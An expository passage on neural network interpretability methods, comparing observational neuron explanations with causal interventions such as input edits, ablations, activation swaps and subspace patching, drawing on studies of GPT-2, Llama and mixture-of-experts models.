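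Researchers can check an edit for unintended changes before they look at the neuron. *Causal-Adapter* (2025), which covers methods for editing images, scores edits for effectiveness (whether the intended property changed) and minimality (how little else changed). Researchers can also run a control edit, such as replacing a plane with a similar plane. This should barely affect a plane neuron, so any large change in activation must come from the editing itself or from a detail that differs between the planes.

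It isn't always obvious which other features should stay the same. In *Causal-Adapter*'s brain scans, changing a patient's age also changes brain volume, as it would in a real patient. But an experimenter who wants to know whether a neuron responds to other signs of age has to hold brain volume fixed, even if the resulting scan is unlikely.

Most methods that automatically look for an edit that changes a model's output search the entire input, and so often change features that are merely correlated with the label, according to *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025). Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) point out in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* that standard gradient-based methods tend to make changes that people can't see but that greatly alter the prediction. Such an edit does cause the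 prediction to change, but it doesn't correspond to any feature a person could name.

Restricting the search to realistic pictures helps, but the most informative pictures are often unrealistic. A picture of a plane in a kitchen is a good test of whether a neuron responds to planes or to sky, but the network was probably never trained on one. The neuron's response to it is a real property of the network, but may not predict the network's behaviour on ordinary photographs well. Pictures of planes in hangars or on wet runways are a reasonable compromise. If they lead to the same conclusion as the kitchen picture, the result is less likely to depend on the strangeness of the scene.

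### From the picture to the neuron's input

A neuron receives numbers from earlier units, so even a perfect edit to the picture changes the neuron's input only indirectly. Removing a plane removes its wings, its windows and a large cross-shaped outline. If a plain cross of the same size also raised the activation by 4.7, the plane would matter only because it contains a cross, and on a list of features that included "cross shape", it would be a proxy for that feature. Narrower edits, such as removing only the wings, can test such alternatives, but only those that someone has thought of.

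The network's estimate of a feature can also be wrong. Earlier layers may fail to detect a distant plane or may misclassify a windmill as one. If removing a small plane from an image doesn't change the neuron's activation, either the neuron doesn't respond to planes or the earlier layers never detected this one.

Weichwald and colleagues' basic rule has the same limit, because it identifies effects of a stimulus but not whether they are direct. They partly solve this by combining the two kinds of model. If a signal varies with the stimulus but adds nothing to a decoder that already has all the other signals, it must be an indirect effect. In their recordings, this suggested that some higher brain areas responded to the stimulus only through other areas.

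That inference is risky in an artificial network because it relies on signals not being exact functions of one another. If a later neuron exactly copies an earlier one, each makes the other redundant for decoding, and the rule would label both effects as indirect. The experimenter can find out which signal the neuron depends on by changing the earlier unit directly and keeping the picture the same.

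## Experiments that change activations inside the network

Setting a unit's activation directly avoids the difficulty of editing an input, such as removing a plane from a photograph without disturbing the sky. Setting an upstream unit's activation tests what drives a neuron. Most large studies of neuron explanations instead set the activation of the neuron itself, which tests its effects rather than what drives it. Singh and colleagues did this when they set Othello neurons to zero.

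The results of such tests vary a lot. In ResNet-50, explanations with higher correlation scores were also better substitutes for the neuron, but in GPT-2 XL even the highest-scoring explanations had almost no causal support.

### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Jing Huang and colleagues tested the explanations that GPT-4 had written for OpenAI's 2023 project. They started with an observational test of 300 neurons, drawn at random from about 1,700 whose explanations had a correlation score of at least 0.8. For each neuron, a language model listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had the language model judge whether the passages fit the explanation.

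On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the text that fitted its explanation, but only 50% of the text it fired on fitted that explanation. The mean F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0 when the researchers paired explanations with random neurons. Using a small trained classifier to set the cut-off for "firing" raised the mean score only to 0.60. One neuron described as responding to "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

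Another experiment swaps activations between prompts. A model that reads "The year after 2023 is" should continue with 2024. Suppose the experimenter replaces a neuron's activation on this prompt with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron carries the year to later layers, the model should now answer 2001. The swap tests the neuron's effects, but it can change the answer only if the neuron responds differently to the two years.

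Huang and colleagues applied this test to groups of neurons with explanations about numbers, verbs, places or times, which together make up 27% of all explanations. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb into the past tense and naming a country's capital. For each task, they ranked the neurons in three ways, swapped between 1% and 100% of them, starting from the top of each ranking, and counted how often the model gave the expected answer. Ranking neurons by GPT-4's explanations worked about as well as ranking them at random, except for numbers, where it worked better. They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

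The remaining ranking used correlation, putting neurons at the top if they were highly active on the relevant words in the test sentences and less active on other words. It did far better than GPT-4's explanations. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the causal effect. Correlation was therefore a useful guide to which neurons mattered, unlike the written descriptions. The descriptions are often vague (more than 30% contain "related to"), and the correlation ranking had the advantage of using the test sentences.

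The swap can also have no effect when an explanation is correct. A neuron that fires equally on every year fits the explanation "years" perfectly, but its activation is the same for 2000 and 2023, so swapping it changes nothing. The result is strong evidence against using these explanations to decide which neurons to edit. The F1 scores, which come from observation, are more relevant evidence about what makes the neurons fire.

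### What triggers a neuron and what it promotes

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, gave each feature description two scores, one for how well it described what activates the feature and one for how well it described the feature's effect on the model's output. The features included 2,560 neurons from Llama-3.1-8B Instruct.

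For the trigger test, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the neuron's average activation is higher on the first five. For the output test, the researchers set the neuron's activation to unusually high or low values while the network continues phrases such as "I think that". They do the same with two randomly chosen neurons. A judge model then picks which of the three sets of text matches the description, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

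| Basis of the description | Passed the trigger test | Passed the output test |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that activate the neuron most | 85.6% | 36.9% |
| The same, choosing the best of several descriptions | 89.8% | 39.0% |
| Words favoured or disfavoured by the neuron's output weights | 71.2% | 45.8% |
| Words whose scores change most when the neuron is amplified | 74.0% | 43.8% |
| All three kinds of evidence | 86.2% | 41.8% |

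Descriptions based on activating texts were good at predicting triggers but barely better than guessing at predicting effects. A description unrelated to the neuron would pass the trigger test about half the time, because one set of sentences has to activate the neuron more than the other. After allowing for guessing on both tests, descriptions based on activating texts correctly described the triggers of roughly 71% of neurons and the effects of 5%. Descriptions based on output weights were right about triggers for 42% of neurons and effects for 19%.

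Descriptions based on neurons' output weights, which can be read without any intervention, predicted the neurons' effects at least as well as descriptions based on amplifying them. The weights can therefore provide evidence about a neuron's effects as well as about what drives it. Neither kind of description predicted effects well, perhaps because a single neuron changes the text too little for a judge to notice.

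Descriptions of what activates a unit and of what its output does can also complement each other. One unit in the study activates on text about bidding and competition, and its output makes words for war more likely. Together, these facts suggest that the unit helps the model produce phrases such as "bidding war" and "trade war".

The difference between what activates a unit and how the unit affects the output varies by type of unit. For sparse units in the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, descriptions based on activating texts passed the output test 71.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for descriptions based on output weights.

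The trigger test does change the input, but it is only a loose test of what drives the neuron's activation. New sentences about a topic also share vocabulary, style and grammar, so a description can pass even if it names something that merely correlates with the real driver.

### Two comparisons that concern larger units

Two studies from 2026 compare observational and causal measures directly. Both concern units larger than neurons, and both test effects.

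A mixture-of-experts model divides a layer into sub-networks called experts, each containing many neurons. A router chooses a few experts for every token. People who want to shrink such a model often remove the experts that score lowest on some statistic, such as how often the router chooses them. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested whether four such statistics predict which experts matter: how often the router chooses an expert, the average weight the router gives it when chosen, the size of its activations, and how much those activations vary.

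One study used three models with 60 or 64 experts per layer, of which four to eight are active at once. At each of 200 tokens, it measured how much the model's loss rose after removing the active expert that ranked highest on a statistic, and did the same for the lowest-ranked active expert. With four statistics and five layers in each model, this gave 60 comparisons. None showed a reliable difference after correction for the number of tests, and all the effects were smaller than 0.23 standard deviations. If the differences followed a normal distribution, an effect of 0.23 would mean that removing the higher-ranked expert raised the loss more about 59% of the time.

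Of the 60 effects, 44 are positive, including 14 of the 15 for activation size, although Engmann and colleagues describe the signs as inconsistent. A very weak relationship therefore seems more likely than none, but it would help little in choosing which experts to remove.

Redundancy seems to be the main reason for the result. The researchers removed up to seven of the eight active experts in five of the first ten layers of one model, OLMoE, and the loss never rose by more than 0.083 on average. In the last layer, removing seven raised it by 0.431. If a layer works almost as well without most of its active experts, no statistic can identify the ones it needs.

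*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found more support for descriptions of experts in the same model. For each of 30 experts, the researchers used its description to write sentences in which it should promote a particular word. In most cases the expert was among the eight largest contributors to that word in its layer, and in 80% of control sentences the router didn't choose it. But the study measured what each expert adds to the output without testing what happens when it is removed. The model may not need an expert that adds a lot if other experts add the same thing.

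*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the sparse features active when a language model answered a question directly with those active when it answered after writing out its reasoning. Each sparse feature is a pattern across the model's whole internal vector. The researchers used three correlational measures of how well the two sets of features matched. For a causal measure, they removed the shared features and recorded how much the answer's probability fell.

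Across five models and four sets of questions, the average rank correlations between these measures of overlap and the causal measure ranged from about 0 to 0.2. When overlap was above the median, the chance of an above-median causal effect was only 54%, compared with 50% overall.

When Qwen3-8B answered school science questions, removing the shared features lowered the probability of its answer by an average of 0.92, while removing the same number of other active features lowered it by less than 0.2. However, the overlap didn't predict which answers would depend most on the shared features. This may be partly because the fall in probability often varied little, as the median fall for this model and question set was 1.00.

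Activation strength, a different observational measure, did much better. When Wang and colleagues removed the same number of features chosen only by this measure, the probability fell by 0.94. Like the correlation ranking in GPT-2 XL, this result shows that some observational statistics identify units with large effects. Researchers can find out which ones only by comparing the statistics with interventions.

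### Why good predictions can fail causal tests

Later layers may not use a feature that a neuron tracks perfectly. If all of a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, removing it has no effect on the network's output, even if the explanation of what activates it is right. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports a less extreme mismatch between activations and effects in a vision transformer. In the deeper half of the network, removing groups of units chosen by their activations harmed recognition of other classes more than recognition of the classes the groups were meant to represent.

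Other units may also compensate. Suppose the output is 1 if either of two neurons is active, and both are. Removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output to 0. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) measures such interactions as

I(i, j) = Δ(i and j) − Δ(i) − Δ(j)

where Δ is the effect of intervening on the neurons in brackets. In the example, I = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, so a test of one neuron at a time would miss the whole effect. The study intervenes on every possible subset of 12 neurons, which takes 4,096 combinations. For 40 neurons there would be more than a trillion.

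Compensation can also come from later parts of the network. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) distinguishes relays, which pass a change on, from counterweights, which oppose it. If an ablation removes the signal that a counterweight normally opposes, the opposition disappears too, and the output changes less than it otherwise would. A statistic calculated from the weights ranked later components by how strongly they were coupled to the ablated part, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82, but distinguishing relays from counterweights required an intervention.

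Some neurons have clear, specific effects. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) examines a Sudoku model with neurons that match cells where only one digit is still possible. The researchers took 1,000 boards with two such cells and set the neuron or neurons for one cell to their average activation. The correct digit's raw score in that cell fell by 11.4, and its probability fell by 0.59. The score for the other cell rose slightly, by 0.66. Because both cells are on the same board, general damage to the model can't explain the difference.

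More often, the effect is real but small. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-examined neurons that earlier research had linked to false answers. Suppressing them lowered accuracy by about 2.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 0.9 on another, while suppressing random neurons in the same layers did not have this effect. The neurons therefore affect accuracy, but in the opposite direction from what the name "hallucination neurons" suggests.

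An intervention can also put the network into a state that no input produces. Suppose two neurons are always either both at 0 or both at 10. If an experimenter sets one to 0 while the other is at 10, later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training. Setting it to its average of 5 creates another such combination. The later layers' response may then be weak evidence of how they normally work. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common methods often produce activations outside the network's natural range of states, and it mentions experiments that multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

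It isn't clear how much setting activations to zero distorts the results. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared setting groups of neurons to zero with setting them to their averages. The resulting drops in accuracy were closely correlated (0.80 to 0.98, depending on the method and the size of the group). The choice of zero therefore seems to matter little, although both replacements can create unnatural combinations of activations and so could distort the results in the same way. Smaller changes are probably safer. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites research in which unwanted interactions grew with the distance between the original and substituted activations.

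### Activating a dormant pathway

Researchers often look for a feature in a combination of neurons, known as a direction or subspace, because single neurons rarely represent a whole concept. They test a direction by patching, which replaces the activation along that direction with its value from another input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the output as predicted even though the network doesn't normally use that direction.

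Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The unit h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The unit h₂ could affect the output but never changes, so it is dormant. Only h₃ carries the signal from the input to the output.

Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in the value from x = 5 along the direction that weights h₁ and h₂ equally. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) for x = 1 and (5, 0, 5) for x = 5. The difference along this direction comes entirely from h₁, but the patch splits it equally between h₁ and h₂, adding 2 to each. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. We would expect this output if the direction carried the input, but the patch produced it by creating a route through h₂ that the network never uses.

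Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model correctly continues with "Mary", partly by keeping track of which name came first. The researchers trained a direction in the neurons of layer 8 so that patching it between sentences with the names in opposite orders would make the model favour "John". They measured the percentage of the model's preference for the correct name that patching removed.

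| What the researchers patched | Fall in preference | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| All the neurons in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| The trained direction in those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The "disconnected part" is the part of a direction that the next set of weights cancels out, like h₁ in the example. The layer's 3,072 neurons write only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the layer have no effect on the output. Removing the disconnected part takes away most of the effect of the direction in layer 8, but little of the effect of the one in the residual stream. Patching the whole layer, which sets every neuron to a value from a real sentence,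 doesn't weaken the preference at all.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They apply the same check to h₃, the unit that carries the signal in the three-unit network. Raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so that combination counts as disconnected, and it overlaps with h₃. Without this overlap, patching h₃ from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the check wrongly rejects h₃.

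Makelov and colleagues had acknowledged that the distinction is artificial in their small example, because one can redescribe its hidden units so that the suspicious direction carries the signal. In a real model, they say, such a redescription would have to mix the layer's neurons with other components. The layer might also contain two real signals that normally cancel out, with the patch changing only one of them. They consider this unlikely because it would have to be true of almost every layer between two communicating components.

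Wu and colleagues also argue that the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. They think a search has found nothing if the resulting direction switches only 4.2% of answers. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so one that removes half the preference is important even if the answer stays the same. The original preference gave odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name, and a 46.7% fall in that preference would reduce the odds to roughly 6.5 to 1. That is a large change, though the model would still usually answer "Mary".

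Makelov and colleagues also trained directions to change a model's answer about a single fact, such as the location of a landmark. Wu and colleagues point out that a direction trained on one pair of facts may only force the answer it was trained to produce. They would instead train the direction on many examples and test it on others.

The reply shows that removing the disconnected part isn't a reliable test on its own. But it doesn't explain why, in layer 8, patching one direction has a large effect while patching all the neurons has none. Both teams agree that the residual stream carries the information about name order, and Wu and colleagues' direction in that stream switched 70% of answers, compared with 4% in the layer's neurons. It is sensible to compare any patch with one that replaces the whole component.

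Swapping single neurons between real inputs avoids this particular problem, because swapping h₁ or h₂ alone in the small network changes nothing. Forcing a neuron to an arbitrary value doesn't, because setting h₂ to 1 adds 2 to the output even though no input ever activates h₂. The output tests on Llama neurons used forced activations, so they show what a neuron can do, which may differ from what it does on ordinary text.

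### Tracing a picture's effect through the network

An intervention can distinguish the effects of a wing unit and a sky unit on the neuron even when both are active in exactly the same pictures, which a fit cannot do. The weights already give this information for units that feed directly into the neuron, so the experiment is more useful when the units are several layers back and their signals reach the neuron by many routes.

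Researchers can combine changing an activation with editing the picture. Suppose removing a plane from the picture lowers a neuron's activation from 5.0 to 0.3. The experimenter runs the edited picture again, but gives the wing unit the activation it had when the plane was there. If the neuron's activation rises to 3.5, restoring this one unit recovers 3.2 of the 4.7 points lost.

If the activation stays at 0.3, the neuron may still depend on the wing unit. A neuron that needs both wings and a body won't respond when only the wing signal is restored. The experimenter can check this by running the original picture with the wing unit set to its value from the edited one. The activation of such a neuron should fall. If either signal is enough to activate the neuron, restoring the wing unit has a large effect and removing it has none. Running the experiment both ways distinguishes these cases,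 at least for the pictures tested.

Like the weights, these experiments can't show whether "wing unit" is the right name, because setting the unit's activation bypasses whatever normally makes it fire. To check the name, the experimenter would have to change the wings in the picture and their contrast with the background separately.
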